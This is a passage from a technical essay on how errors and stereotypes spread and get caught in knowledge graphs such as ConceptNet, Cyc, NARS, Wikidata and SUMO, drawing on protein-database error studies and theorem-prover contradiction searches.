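To do this on a large scale, AnalogySpace arranges ConceptNet as a table with a row for each concept and a column for each feature, such as "has fur". An entry is positive if people have asserted the feature, negative if they have denied it and zero if nothing is known. AnalogySpace then uses truncated singular value decomposition to approximate the table with a small number of underlying patterns, 50 in the published test. The approximation fills in many of the zeros. An entry gets a high value if similar concepts have the feature, even if nobody ever asserted it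 for that concept.

A table of four professions shows how this spreads a slanted assertion while weakening it. Suppose that lawyers, notaries, bankers and accountants all "work in an office" and "handle documents", and that an editor has added "dishonest" for lawyers only. Each recorded feature has the value 1. If the approximation keeps only one pattern (and leaves out the scaling that AnalogySpace applies to each row), the value of "dishonest" drops from 1 to 0.30 for lawyers and rises from 0 to 0.26 for each of the others.

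Suppose that editors have called lawyers, bankers and accountants dishonest. The value for these three is 0.86, and notaries get 0.61 even though nobody has called them dishonest. The method can't distinguish a shared prejudice from a real resemblance, and it counts both as evidence.

AnalogySpace is much better at finding isolated mistakes than common stereotypes. Speer and colleagues used it to find bad assertions, such as "books taste good", that have little support from similar concepts. An assertion that many people believe about many similar groups will tend to have that support, so AnalogySpace will tend to miss it.

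They also asked 40 students and recent graduates to rate assertions from several sources, on a scale from −1 for false or nonsensical to 2 for generally true. AnalogySpace's guesses scored 1.03 on average, compared with 1.32 for assertions that people had entered and −0.64 for random combinations. So most of the guesses were at least sensible, though the raters would presumably have rated a stereotype they shared as true.

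The website Open Mind Commons showed such guesses to volunteers for approval. An approved guess can become a stated assertion and support more guesses, so one error or prejudice can lead to others. Nobody has measured how much this happened in ConceptNet, but biologists have measured something similar in protein databases.

### Copied errors in protein databases

A protein's annotation describes what the protein does, for example which chemical reaction it speeds up. Experiments to find this out are slow, so databases usually copy the annotation from a protein with a similar sequence of amino acids. The copy can then serve as the source for another copy. UniProtKB is the most widely used database of protein functions. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* cites estimates that only between 0.5% (or less) and 15% of the proteins in UniProtKB have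 a link to experimental data.

*Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) models chains of annotation errors mathematically, building on a simpler model from 2002. In its most basic form, the calculation is the same as for a chain of premises. If the original annotation is right with probability q and each copying step keeps it right with probability c, then the copy after k steps is right with probability q × c^k, ignoring wrong annotations that become right by accident.

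The value of c depends heavily on how similar the two proteins are. *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes* tested annotations taken from the most similar protein in Swiss-Prot, the manually curated part of UniProtKB. The annotation was right for 46 of 47 proteins when the sequences were at least 80% identical. It was right 85% of the time when they were between 50% and 80% identical, and 61% of the time below 50%. If errors were independent, three steps in a row at 85% would leave 61% of annotations right.

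In the one failure among the 47, the last step was between close relatives, but the annotation was wrong because of an earlier step. Swiss-Prot lists a certain transport protein as acting on ribose and galactose, probably because of *E. coli* proteins that are only 44–47% identical to it. The protein in the test was 80% identical to this transport protein, but experiments showed that the tested protein is important for using a different sugar, fucose.

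*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known large-scale measurement of annotation errors. It covered 7,255 sequences in four databases, drawn from 37 enzyme families whose functions were well known from experiments. In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, which relied mainly on automatic annotation, average rates for groups of related families ranged from 3% to more than 60%.

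Wrong annotations in the GenBank NR database also became more common over time, rising from almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 to about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues found that after one protein was misannotated, similar proteins with the same error were often added in later years. For example, one bacterial protein was labelled "mandelate racemase" although its sequence pointed to a different enzyme, and 11 very similar proteins had the same wrong label.

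This is good evidence of copying, but it isn't proof, because the records don't show where each annotation came from. The same program could have made the same mistake on 12 similar proteins independently. Greater use of automatic methods could also have raised the error rate without long chains of copying. Direct traces of copying are rare, but *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports one, the misspelling "Putaitve" in 99 protein entries. Many of those entries fell into families of similar proteins, as expected if software had copied the description with its typo.

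Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, compared annotations made with and without sequence similarity. They added artificial errors at known rates, measured how much these reduced the agreement between similar proteins, and used the results to estimate how many errors were already there. They estimated error rates of 13% to 18% for annotations made without similarity and 49% for those made with it. If each similarity-based annotation were copied once from an annotation made without similarity, the copying step would be right only about 60% of the time. But several copying steps, each more accurate, would also give 49%, so we can't tell from the estimate how many steps there were. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of protein.

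In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist later ran laboratory tests on 122 representative sequences from one class of enzymes and inferred that at least 78% of the class might be wrongly annotated. This result covers only one class, and Schnoes and colleagues warn that the families they studied were probably harder than average to annotate.

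### What carries over to curated graphs

The protein results are most relevant to systems like AnalogySpace, in which each guess can introduce a new error and an approved guess becomes a source for others. They would also be relevant to a Wikidata bot that copied statements between similar items, but they are much less relevant to Cyc's class hierarchy. If nurses really are medical professionals, concluding that Ana, a nurse, is one adds no new error, however many links the software follows. The rise to 40% in GenBank NR therefore can't be used to predict how errors spread in Cyc.

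Cyc also keeps the justification for each conclusion, but protein databases often don't record where a copied annotation came from, according to *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022). This makes errors difficult to trace and correct. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the wrong annotations in GenBank NR, 96% were unchanged. When biologists can identify the source, a correction can work quickly. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a program that misclassified an enzyme because Swiss-Prot had a wrong entry for a similar protein. After the researchers corrected that entry, the program classified the enzyme correctly.

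The damage also depends on the kind of error. In GenBank NR, 85% of the errors that Schnoes and colleagues found were annotations more specific than the evidence allowed. An editor would make the same kind of error in a class hierarchy by classifying Ana as a surgeon when he knows only that she is a medical professional. She may not be a surgeon, but the software's inferences that she is a medical professional, a professional and a person are still true. An auditor who counted every conclusion drawn from the wrong link as false would therefore overestimate the damage.

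Swiss-Prot's low error rate is encouraging evidence for hand curation, but a few protein families had high error rates even there, and its curators concentrate on proteins that scientists already understand well. No comparable study of Cyc, ConceptNet or Wikidata has had people judge a random sample of derived assertions and grouped the results by the number of inference steps behind them.

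## How a graph settles conflicting statements

A wrong assertion can spread freely only if nothing else in the graph contradicts it, and often something does. For example, one editor may have entered that Carla works without pay and another that she draws a salary. The software then needs a way to handle both. Cyc mostly weighs arguments without using numbers. A rival approach, Non-Axiomatic Reasoning, keeps a running count of the evidence for and against each statement. Wikidata lets its editors decide, and ConceptNet mostly leaves conflicts unresolved.

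### Defaults that outlive their exceptions

In Cyc, the outcome of a conflict depends first on how an ontologist marked the assertions. New knowledge can override an assertion marked as default-true, and exceptions can have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus give the example of teachers, who typically sit a lot. Gym teachers are an exception, and one particular gym teacher may be an exception among gym teachers.

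An exceptionless assertion allows no counterexamples. If an editor had marked "professionals get paid for their work" as exceptionless in the small graph, it would contradict "Carla works without pay", and one of the two would have to be removed. Marking a mere generalisation as exceptionless makes every true counterexample look like a mistake.

Default-true assertions have the opposite weakness. Even if editors recorded 40 honest lawyers as exceptions, "lawyers are dishonest" would still apply in full to the 41st.

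### Weighing arguments in Cyc

Cyc's ontologists originally gave every assertion a numerical certainty factor. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) explains why they stopped. An ontologist might write 0.99982 for the likelihood that you can see another person's nose but not their heart, when all anyone really knows is that the probability is high. Builders of other systems had adjusted the fourth and fifth decimal places so that one rule would narrowly beat another. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc kept numbers only where real statistics existed. Elsewhere, an ontologist can state that one assertion is less likely than another without saying by how much.

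To answer a question, Cyc collects all the arguments it can find for and against each possible answer. It discards any that contradict themselves and uses further rules to choose among the rest. One rule ranks specific arguments above general ones. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard living in Vitoria. The argument about Vitoria is more specific, so Cyc concludes that Fred speaks mainly Basque.

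In this example, the rule favours a false specific premise over a true general one, because most people in the real Vitoria speak Spanish at home. Preferring specific assertions is usually right, since they take more detail into account, but it also lets a specific mistake override a correct generalisation.

Copeland criticised several of Cyc's other preferences, including one for shorter arguments. Copeland objects that a short argument is not necessarily a good one. For instance, classical logic needs only two steps to prove from two contradictory premises that the world ended ten minutes ago. The objection is right, but the preference is still a reasonable rule of thumb, since shorter arguments tend to have fewer doubtful premises.

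Cyc also gives preference to arguments with a stronger "causal flavour". Copeland tests this on a standard puzzle in which an assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda in the head. By default, loaded guns stay loaded and living people stay alive. Cyc could therefore conclude either that the gun was still loaded and Freda is dead, or that Freda is alive and the gun must have become unloaded. The Cyc researcher R. V. Guha solved this by preferring the story in which every change has a known kind of cause. Cyc has a rule that being shot with a loaded gun kills people, but it has no explanation for the gun becoming unloaded, so it concludes that Freda is dead.

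Copeland replies that this works only as long as Cyc has no information about how guns get unloaded. If an ontologist adds the true statement that removing the bullets unloads a gun, both stories have a possible cause, and Cyc can no longer reach the correct conclusion. Copeland was writing about Cyc's design from around 1990, which Cycorp may have improved since.

When Cyc finds strong arguments on both sides and can't rank them, it accepts neither the statement nor its negation. Cycorp calls this the right course of action, and no answer is often better than a wrong one. But if a false assertion supports even one strong argument against a true conclusion, it can cause Cyc to withhold that conclusion and anything that depends on it.

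The preferences also need auditing. According to *The Representation of Defaults in Cyc* (Guha, 1990), Cyc handles them in the knowledge base instead of building them into its logic. This makes them easy to change, but they can be wrong or slanted like any other assertion. A rule such as "prefer police reports to defendants' accounts" would settle every conflict between the two in favor of the police. An auditor who sampled only statements about particular defendants would miss it.

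### How contexts confine errors and shelter them

Cyc can also keep conflicting assertions apart. Each assertion belongs to one or more contexts, and only assertions in the same context have to be consistent with each other. According to *Microtheories* (Yuret, 1997), nearly everything in Cyc was in one default context at the time of a 1990 progress report. By 1996 Cyc had more than 500 contexts, and by 2023 it had about 10,000 named ones.

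A context states its shared assumptions once. For example, the context for normal physical conditions assumes that temperature and pressure are in their usual range, so it can contain "fluorine is a gas". Specific contexts inherit everything from the more general ones above them, so the context for Canadian professional hockey inherits from those for hockey, professional sports and the real world. When Cyc answers a question in a context, it uses only the assertions there and in the contexts above it. In the Star Wars context it can name several Jedi, while in the real-world context it answers that there are none.

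Keeping a statement in its own context can confine an error. If an ontologist puts "lawyers are dishonest" in a context for popular beliefs, Cyc can use it to predict what people will say about Carla, but not to conclude in the real-world context that she is dishonest. Kahlert and Sullivan, in *Microtheories*, recommend the same treatment for a belief they found in Old Norse poetry, that boiling water doesn't hurt a person who is telling the truth. A scholar needs this belief to follow the story, but it has to stay out of the context for everyday physics.

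An error's reach therefore depends on which context it is in. A mistake in the hockey context affects only that context and any below it, while a mistake in the real-world context affects far more contexts. When Kahlert and Sullivan wrote, ontologists also could not exclude a single inherited assertion from a more specific context. To inherit only part of a general context, they had to split the general context in two. If the unwanted assertion was default-true, they could at least override it with an exception.

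Contexts can also separate an error from the evidence against it. The Norse poems disagree about whether the hero Sigurd died in a forest, in a hall or in bed. Kahlert and Sullivan remove the contradiction by giving each poem its own context. This works well for comparing poems, but it can leave factual errors uncorrected. Suppose the context for a charity's volunteers contains "Carla works without pay", while the context for its payroll records a monthly payment to her. Each context is consistent on its own, so Cyc can go on treating Carla as unpaid in the volunteer context without consulting the payroll record that would correct it.

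Cyc can compare contexts on request. The `ist` operator, short for "is true in", lets one query refer to several contexts. An ontologist can also create a context that inherits from two others, which exposes any contradiction between them. But the ontologist first has to suspect a conflict between two particular contexts, and 10,000 contexts form just under 50 million pairs.

The tool that warns ontologists about apparent contradictions helps because it shows one person both conflicting assertions. Lenat and Marcus welcome these warnings because they prompt the ontologist to work out where each assertion holds, for instance in which years. This is the right response if both assertions are true in different circumstances. If one is false, moving them into separate contexts also removes the conflict, which makes the false one harder to find. Lenat and Marcus don't say how often ontologists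 separate conflicting assertions and how often they delete one. The tool doesn't warn about a slanted assertion that nothing in the graph contradicts.

Copeland had the opposite worry, that contexts would let too much through. Conclusions from one part of Cyc are available to the others, so Copeland feared that an inconsistency could spread until the affected parts answered yes to every question. Cycorp says that when Cyc reaches distant contexts and finds a contradiction, it stops reasoning in that direction. This should limit the spread of contradictions, but it does nothing about errors that don't contradict anything.

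Errors can spread when Cyc takes an assertion from one context into another. Lenat says it must also bring any assumptions the two contexts don't share. For example, "You can usually see people's noses" assumes adequate light, so it doesn't contradict "you cannot see anything" in the context of total darkness. But Lenat and Marcus say that most of the details shared by a context's assertions are never stated. They think most of these aren't worth stating, but Cyc can't bring along an unstated detail that does matter.

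### Counting evidence in Non-Axiomatic Reasoning

Lenat's team abandoned certainty factors because people had to invent the numbers. The computer scientist Pei Wang also used numbers in his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), but defined them in terms of evidence. People or default settings still supply the values for the initial statements, and the software calculates the rest.

Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, gives each statement two numbers. If w is the total amount of evidence about the statement and w⁺ is the amount in its favour, then

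frequency f = w⁺/w

confidence c = w/(w + k)

where k is a constant, which is 1 in the examples below. After four observations, three of them favourable, the frequency is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.8. Confidence measures how much evidence there is, not how well it agrees. It never reaches 1, because more evidence could always arrive.

When the software combines "nurses are medical professionals" with "medical professionals are professionals", it calculates the values for "nurses are professionals" as

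f = f₁f₂

c = f₁c₁f₂c₂

If every premise has a frequency and confidence of 0.9, a chain of such deductions weakens as follows:

| | Frequency | Confidence | Amount of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| After one step | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| After two steps | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| After three steps | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

After two steps, the frequency equals the probability that three independent premises, each with a 10% error rate, are all true. Confidence falls faster, so direct evidence easily outweighs conclusions from long chains.

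Probabilistic Logic Networks, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues developed, are a close relative. They also give each statement a strength and a confidence, but their usual deduction formula allows for conclusions that are true even though a premise fails. If s_AB is the share of As that are Bs, and s_B is the share of all things that are Bs, then

s_AC = s_AB s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

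Suppose that 90% of As are Bs, 90% of Bs are Cs, and 10% of all things are Bs. The estimated share of As that are Cs is 82% if 20% of all things are Cs, and 89% if 80% are. In NAL, it is 81% in both cases.

NAL deals with conflicting evidence by revision, which adds up the evidence from separate sources. The software converts each confidence back into an amount of evidence, or weight, and takes a weighted average of the frequencies:

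w = c/(1 − c)

f = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂)/(w₁ + w₂)

The new weight is w₁ + w₂. For example, suppose a two-step deduction has given a false conclusion a frequency of 0.73 and a confidence of 0.43. If an editor enters direct evidence against it with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.9, the conclusion's frequency drops to 0.06.

Counterexamples also weaken a stereotype more under NAL's revision than under Cyc's defaults. Suppose someone enters "lawyers are dishonest" with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, and editors then record 40 honest lawyers. If they enter with a confidence of 0.9 both that each person is a lawyer and that the person is not dishonest, NAL counts each lawyer as 0.81 units of evidence against the stereotype, and the frequency falls from 1 to 0.22. But if editors record only the lawyers who commit fraud, the frequency stays at 1 and the confidence rises. Temple University's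 *Measurements of Uncertainty* warns that high confidence doesn't mean a statement is closer to reality.

Evidence against a conclusion also counts against its premises, but not always against the right one. Temple University's *Inference Rules* gives an example with letters for terms, which become "nurse", "surgeon" and "someone who operates" in this version:

| Statement | Frequency and confidence before | After |
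|---|---|---|
| Nurses are surgeons | 1.00, 0.60 | 0.86, 0.64 |
| Surgeons operate | 1.00, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.48 |
| Nurses operate | 0.00, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.81 |

The premise "nurses are surgeons" is false, but the true premise "surgeons operate" loses far more confidence because it started with less evidence. The false premise ends up with slightly higher confidence. A well-supported error can therefore discredit correct statements that have less support.

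### Counting the same evidence twice

Revision assumes that the pieces of evidence are separate. Suppose that one source supports a statement with a frequency of 0.9, another opposes it with a frequency of 0.1, and each has a weight of 4. Revision gives

f = (4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1)/8 = 0.5

c = 8/9 = 0.89

Now suppose that the first source's claim reaches the statement by three different paths and the software treats each as new evidence. The first source then has a weight of 12, so

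f = (12 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1)/16 = 0.70

c = 16/17 = 0.94

Nobody has learned anything new, but the statement looks both more probable and better supported. NAL can also express the statement's uncertainty as the range in which its frequency must stay until one more unit of evidence arrives. The correct range is 0.44 to 0.56, and the inflated one is 0.66 to 0.72. Two more independent sources like the second would be needed to bring the frequency back to 0.5.

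Double counting is a particular danger in a densely connected graph. One slanted claim about lawyers can support similar conclusions about attorneys, notaries and legal professionals, and each of those conclusions can then count as evidence about lawyers.

To address this, Wang gives each input sentence a serial number and attaches to every statement a list of the inputs it is based on, which he calls a stamp. The software uses one statement to revise another only if their stamps have no number in common. It applies the same test before combining two premises, to prevent circular reasoning.

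Stamps have a maximum length, so the check can fail. Suppose a stamp holds only four numbers and the software combines a statement based on inputs 1 to 4 with another based on inputs 5 to 8. It interleaves the two lists and keeps 1, 5, 2 and 6. If the software later reaches the same conclusion from inputs 3 and 9, the two stamps have no number in common, so it counts input 3 twice. Wang considers such failures undesirable but inevitable in a system with limited resources. Longer stamps would make them rarer but would take more storage and slow the checks.

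The test can also leave evidence unused, because a single shared input blocks revision. If one value for a statement rests on inputs 1 and 2 and another rests on inputs 2 and 3, the software can't combine them. It answers with the value that has the higher confidence, so it ignores either input 1 or input 3.

Stamps also can't detect copying that happened before the statements entered the system. NAL treats each arrival of the same sentence as separate evidence, so if ten bots copied the first source's claim, the frequency would rise to 0.83 and the confidence to 0.98. To prevent this, someone would have to record where each contributor got the claim, information that protein databases often lack.

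Cyc's arguments can also share doubtful premises, but an auditor can look for these in the stored chains of reasoning.

### Ranks in Wikidata and weights in ConceptNet

Yuret questioned why Cyc's builders insisted on consistency. A program could store every entry, along with who typed it and when, and report all the different answers with their sources. Wikidata works much like this, and can hold two contradictory dates of birth for the same person, each with its own reference.

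Editors can also give each statement one of three ranks. Most statements have normal rank. Preferred rank marks the best or most current value, such as a city's latest population figure, and deprecated rank marks a statement that editors consider wrong but want to keep on record. Keeping a deprecated statement shows other editors that somebody has already considered and rejected it.

Ranks affect what a query returns. The usual query pattern, which uses the prefix `wdt:`, selects only the highest-ranked statements for each property of an item and never includes deprecated ones. Deprecating a wrong subclass link therefore removes the link, and any conclusions that rested on it alone, from the answers to such queries. A query that goes through the full statement records, with the prefixes `p:` and `ps:`, still returns deprecated statements unless its author filters them out.

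Giving one class link preferred rank can hide other correct links from the usual query. Suppose "nurse" has two correct subclass links, to "medical professional" and "caregiver", and an editor gives preferred rank to the second. The usual query then ignores the first link, and Ana, a nurse, disappears from the list of medical professionals, although nobody has deleted anything or entered anything false.

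Ranks aren't calculated from evidence. A statement with three references doesn't automatically outrank a statement with one, so copied references can't raise a rank by themselves, but they can still persuade an editor. Ranks also don't carry over from premises to conclusions. If a query follows five class links of normal rank and one of them is disputed, the result doesn't show the dispute.

ConceptNet gives each link a single positive weight, usually 1 and higher if more sources support it. This weight is closer to NAL's w⁺ than to a probability, since it measures only support. ConceptNet records denials as separate links, with relations such as "not capable of", and these don't reduce the weight of the link they contradict. A claim that four people entered and 40 would reject can therefore have the same weight as one that everybody accepts.

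Wang (2011), in *Formalization of Evidence*, argues that a single number can represent a degree of belief but lacks the information needed to revise it. A program that receives only ConceptNet's weights therefore can't calculate how much contrary evidence should change them. Repetition also raises the weight of a popular stereotype just as it raises the weight of a well-known fact, so an auditor who looks for errors only among low-weight links will miss the most common prejudices.

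### The missing test

No published study seems to have applied revision to a large curated graph and checked the results against human judgments. Wang's specification defines the formulas but doesn't test their accuracy, and the nurse example above has only three inputs. There is also no published figure for how often Cyc resolves conflicting arguments correctly.

A test of revision could use statements that people have already judged, such as the 9,344 in the DBpedia sample. Researchers would collect evidence about each statement from several sources, combine it by revision, and check whether about 90% of the statements with a frequency near 0.9 are true. Running the test with and without stamps would show how much double counting affects the results. Wang doesn't promise that frequencies will match the truth, since they summarise only the evidence the system has received, but anyone who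 relies on the conclusions needs to know how closely they match.

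## Exposing errors through contradictions and test questions

An auditor can also find errors in a graph by checking the conclusions drawn from it. If two conclusions contradict each other, at least one premise or rule behind them is wrong, and software can detect the contradiction without outside information about the subject. If a conclusion contradicts an answer the auditor already knows, at least one premise or rule behind that conclusion is wrong. Either check can expose a single bad assertion that a random sample would almost certainly miss.

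### Anything follows from a contradiction

If an editor adds "every lawyer is a profession" to the small graph of twelve statements, Carla becomes both a person and a profession, which statement 12 rules out. The graph then implies both that she is a person and that she isn't. In classical logic, three lines lead from there to any conclusion at all:

1. Carla is a person, and Carla is not a person.
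2. Carla is a person, or Ana is a surgeon. (This follows from the first half of line 1, since an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
3. Ana is a surgeon. (This follows from line 2, since the second half of line 1 rules out the other option.)

The same three lines would prove that Ana is an astronaut. Logicians call this explosion.

In practice, a contradiction often does little damage. Pease and Schulz report in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* that people used SUMO productively and accurately while it still contained undiscovered contradictions, which were so deep that theorem provers rarely reached them. It is also easy to check whether a proof relies on contradictory axioms. Most provers prove a statement by assuming it is false and drawing conclusions until they reach a contradiction. The proof answers the question only if it uses that assumption. Otherwise,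 the axioms themselves contradict each other, and the proof can help locate the error.

To search for contradictions deliberately, the auditor leaves out the question and runs the prover on the axioms alone. Given unlimited time, the prover would find any contradiction that exists. If none exists, it may run forever, so stopping it before it finds one doesn't prove that the graph is consistent. A different kind of program, a model finder, can prove consistency by constructing an imaginary world in which all the axioms hold, but Pease and Schulz say that SUMO is far too large for this.

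### Disjoint classes as a check

A graph without negative statements can't contradict itself. Without statement 12, the small graph could say that Carla is both a person and a profession, which would be odd but not contradictory. Disjointness statements add negative information efficiently, because one statement about two classes also covers all their subclasses and members. Wikidata's disjointness statements and constraint reports, which the next section examines, rely on the same idea.

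*Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies* (Álvez, Gonzalez-Dios and Rigau, 2020) examined all pairs of the 2,169 classes in SUMO's core and found that 70% were disjoint. If an editor made one randomly chosen class a subclass of another, the link would cause a contradiction at least 70% of the time, provided the subclass had a member. Real mistakes are probably harder to catch, because editors tend to confuse similar classes. For example, "Every nurse is a surgeon" is wrong, but the two classes aren't disjoint, since somebody could qualify as both.

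The contradiction arises only if the small graph contains a lawyer. Without one, "every lawyer is a profession" would only imply that lawyers don't exist, which isn't a contradiction. Stevens (2013) points out in *Trivially satisfiable classes* that software doesn't report that two disjoint classes can't share a member unless somebody asks, although adding such a member would make the whole ontology inconsistent. Álvez, Lucio and Rigau (2017), in *Black-box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies Using WordNet*, deal with empty classes by adding an axiom that every class has at least one member. They use it in Adimen-SUMO, their translation of SUMO's core into first-order logic, the language most provers work with.

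### Searching SUMO and Cyc

Horrocks and Voronkov ran Vampire, a leading theorem prover, on several versions of SUMO and on an ontology about terrorism (*Reasoning Support for Expressive Ontology Languages Using a Theorem Prover*, 2006). Every version of SUMO had numerous axioms that led to contradictions, and Vampire found many of them within seconds. Horrocks and Voronkov suggest that contributors may use the same symbol with different meanings, understand the subject differently or not know logic well. They also explain that checking consistency is harder than answering a question because the prover must search thousands of axioms without a question to start from.

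Voronkov (2006), in *Inconsistencies in Ontologies*, used the contradictions from SUMO and the terrorism ontology to judge the quality of the information in both. Contradictions can lead an auditor to bad axioms, but a later search of SUMO showed that the number of contradictions is a poor measure of the number of bad axioms.

That search used a first-order translation of the 2010 release, with 55,588 formulas. People had believed it was consistent until provers in a competition ran into contradictions while working on other questions. Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues, in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, built a tool that gives the prover a similar focus without needing a question. It works in four steps:

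1. Choose a symbol, such as the name of a relation.
2. Select axioms that contain the symbol.
3. Add axioms that define the other symbols in the selection, then axioms that define the symbols in those, up to a limit. The tool treats an axiom as a definition of its rarest symbol, because people usually define rare terms by means of common ones.
4. Run a prover on this subset for a few seconds.

If any subset is contradictory, so is the whole graph, and the proof lists the axioms responsible.

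Schulz and colleagues chose 600 common, 600 rare and 600 random symbols, and built 27 subsets around each by varying how the tool selected axioms. The prover E had up to three seconds for each of the 48,600 subsets, or at most about 40 hours of processor time in total. It found contradictions in 653 subsets and showed that 6,566 were consistent, but it ran out of time on the remaining 85%. Of the 653 contradictory subsets, 623 were built around common symbols.

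The 653 contradictions came from 67 sets of conflicting axioms, and all 67 contained the same faulty axiom. This axiom defined the union of two classes but used the relation "instance" where it should have used "member". After Schulz and colleagues removed it, the tool found no more contradictions. A random sample of 400 formulas would have had less than a 1% chance of including it.

The tool also found two contradictions in an export of part of OpenCyc. For this export, Schulz and colleagues cite a first-order translation of ResearchCyc, the edition of Cyc for researchers. One contradiction involved seven axioms, two of which confused temporal objects (things that exist in time) with geographical regions. The other involved 20 axioms. Two of those mix up temporal objects and physical parts, but it is less clear that they caused the contradiction. The successful searches in OpenCyc started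 from rare and random symbols, not common ones, so an auditor should try all three kinds.

### A proof with 120 steps

Pease and Schulz later applied the tool to the whole of SUMO, which by then had about 80,000 hand-written statements and came to more than two million formulas in translation. Generating 45,387 subsets took a few hours on a laptop, and running Vampire on them took more than a day. It found one contradiction, with a proof 120 steps long. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

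- Cyclones are a natural hazard in the Southern Ocean, so there has been a cyclone there, and it had an air stream.
- An air stream is a region, and every region has something physical in it.
- Anything located in an air stream is a gas.
- The United Nations is physical, but it is a collection. Collections are disjoint from objects, so it can't be a gas.

Pease and Schulz attribute the contradiction to the third statement, which should apply to *parts* of an air stream. A bird can be located in an air stream without being a gas. After they changed the relation, Vampire and E no longer found the contradiction.

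Their software identifies the essential axioms by removing axioms from the proof one at a time and checking whether the prover can still derive a contradiction. This showed that the contradiction did not depend on the United Nations specifically, because any other collection would also have led to one.

The outline doesn't explain how a rule about air streams came to apply to the United Nations. The likely cause is a typo in the rule as printed, which spells the variable for the thing in the air stream in two different ways. Read literally, the rule means that if anything is located in an air stream, then everything is a gas, including the United Nations. If SUMO itself contains the same typo, changing the relation didn't correct it, and the provers may just have failed to find the contradiction again.

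SUMO's developers typically find a few contradictions a year, mostly because better provers can follow longer chains of reasoning. Simpler software catches the more obvious mistakes earlier. For instance, SUMO's editing tools can check without a theorem prover whether a new class falls under two disjoint classes.

### A test with planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors such a search misses only if they know where the errors are, so Schulz and colleagues planted some in the Mizar Mathematical Library, a large collection of mathematics that people wrote in a formal language. They altered more than 6,000 statements by removing the condition that something is not empty, which is a common omission. One altered statement implied that no natural number is empty, which is false because set theory represents zero as the empty set.

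They then generated 3,600 subsets of the library and ran E on each for up to 30 seconds. E found contradictions in 2,312 subsets, all caused by just eight altered statements. The software restored the correct versions of these eight and repeated the search. After 15 rounds and about 400 hours of processor time, E had exposed 53 altered statements. Vampire then exposed another 29.

Roughly 3,200 altered statements were still in the subsets at the end, so the two provers had found only about 2.5% of the planted errors within their reach. The real detection rate may be somewhat higher, because some of the altered statements may still have been true without the missing condition. The rate would also differ for SUMO or Cyc, and newer provers should do better. Even so, the test suggests that a search can find nothing while most of the errors remain.

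The search finds the easiest contradictions first, so the errors that remain are likely to be those whose contradictions take long proofs to derive. It also can't find a false statement that doesn't conflict with anything, such as a wrong birthplace for Ana in a graph with no other information about where she was born. *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies* (2017) points out that a consistent ontology can still have many other defects.

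### Consistent translations that change the meaning

SUMO's language goes beyond first-order logic, so most provers can work only with a translation, which may not mean the same as the original. Suppose a bug in the translation software reverses every subclass link in the small graph, so that "every nurse is a medical professional" becomes "every medical professional is a nurse". The translated graph is wrong but still consistent, so a search for contradictions won't reveal the bug.

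Benzmüller and Ziener (2013), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*, demonstrate this with a translation of SUMO into higher-order logic that they knew to be unfaithful. When they added some plausible facts about individuals to a small, provably consistent part of it, theorem provers easily exposed the problem. In the small graph, adding that Dan is a medical professional but not a nurse would be enough, because this is compatible with the original graph but contradicts the reversed link. Benzmüller and Ziener recommend including many such facts in consistency checks.

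Álvez, Lucio and Rigau (2015), in *Improving the Competency of First-Order Ontologies*, reply that nobody can prove a translation of SUMO faithful, because SUMO's language has no formal definition of what follows from what. They aim only to improve the reasoning that the translation supports. This is a fair answer to a demand for proof, but it means an audit of their translation isn't quite an audit of SUMO. Their translation, Adimen-SUMO, covers only the core of SUMO, and by 2017 they had corrected more than 100 faulty axioms in it.

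### Questions with known answers

A more direct way to expose a bad translation or axiom is to ask questions whose answers people already know. For their 2015 study, Álvez and colleagues assembled 64 hand-written statements, some from earlier work. A prover should be able to derive 50 of them from the ontology, such as "men cannot be pregnant", but not the other 14, such as "organisms cannot be dead".

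Some expected conclusions were missing because a rule was too narrow. For example, the provers couldn't show that tables don't have brains, because the rule that anything with an animal body part is an animal applied only to organisms. A failed proof doesn't show what is missing, so Álvez and colleagues had to find such faults by reading the axioms.

The provers initially failed to derive "men cannot be pregnant" because SUMO's definitions of contrary attributes were faulty, which blocked most conclusions about attributes. When Álvez and colleagues repaired the definitions, the provers could derive it, but they could also derive "organisms cannot be dead". SUMO classed "dead" as a kind of "unconscious" and "unconscious" as a state of consciousness. Only living agents could have a state of consciousness, so a dead organism would have had to be alive.

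They fixed this by deleting the axiom that made "dead" a kind of "unconscious". That axiom was already in SUMO, but the faulty definitions had kept the prover from using it. Even with the definitions repaired, a search for contradictions would have missed it unless the ontology also included something that had died.

All 50 expected conclusions were derivable from the repaired ontology. This isn't independent evidence that the ontology is good, because Álvez and colleagues had used the same questions to decide what to repair. They needed a separate and much larger set of questions to test it.

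### Thousands of questions from WordNet

Since writing questions by hand is slow, Álvez and colleagues generated them from WordNet, which groups English words into about 118,000 sets of synonyms and records relations between the sets. An existing mapping links most of these sets to classes or attributes in SUMO. In the 2017 study, they combined the two resources to make 7,505 questions of three kinds:

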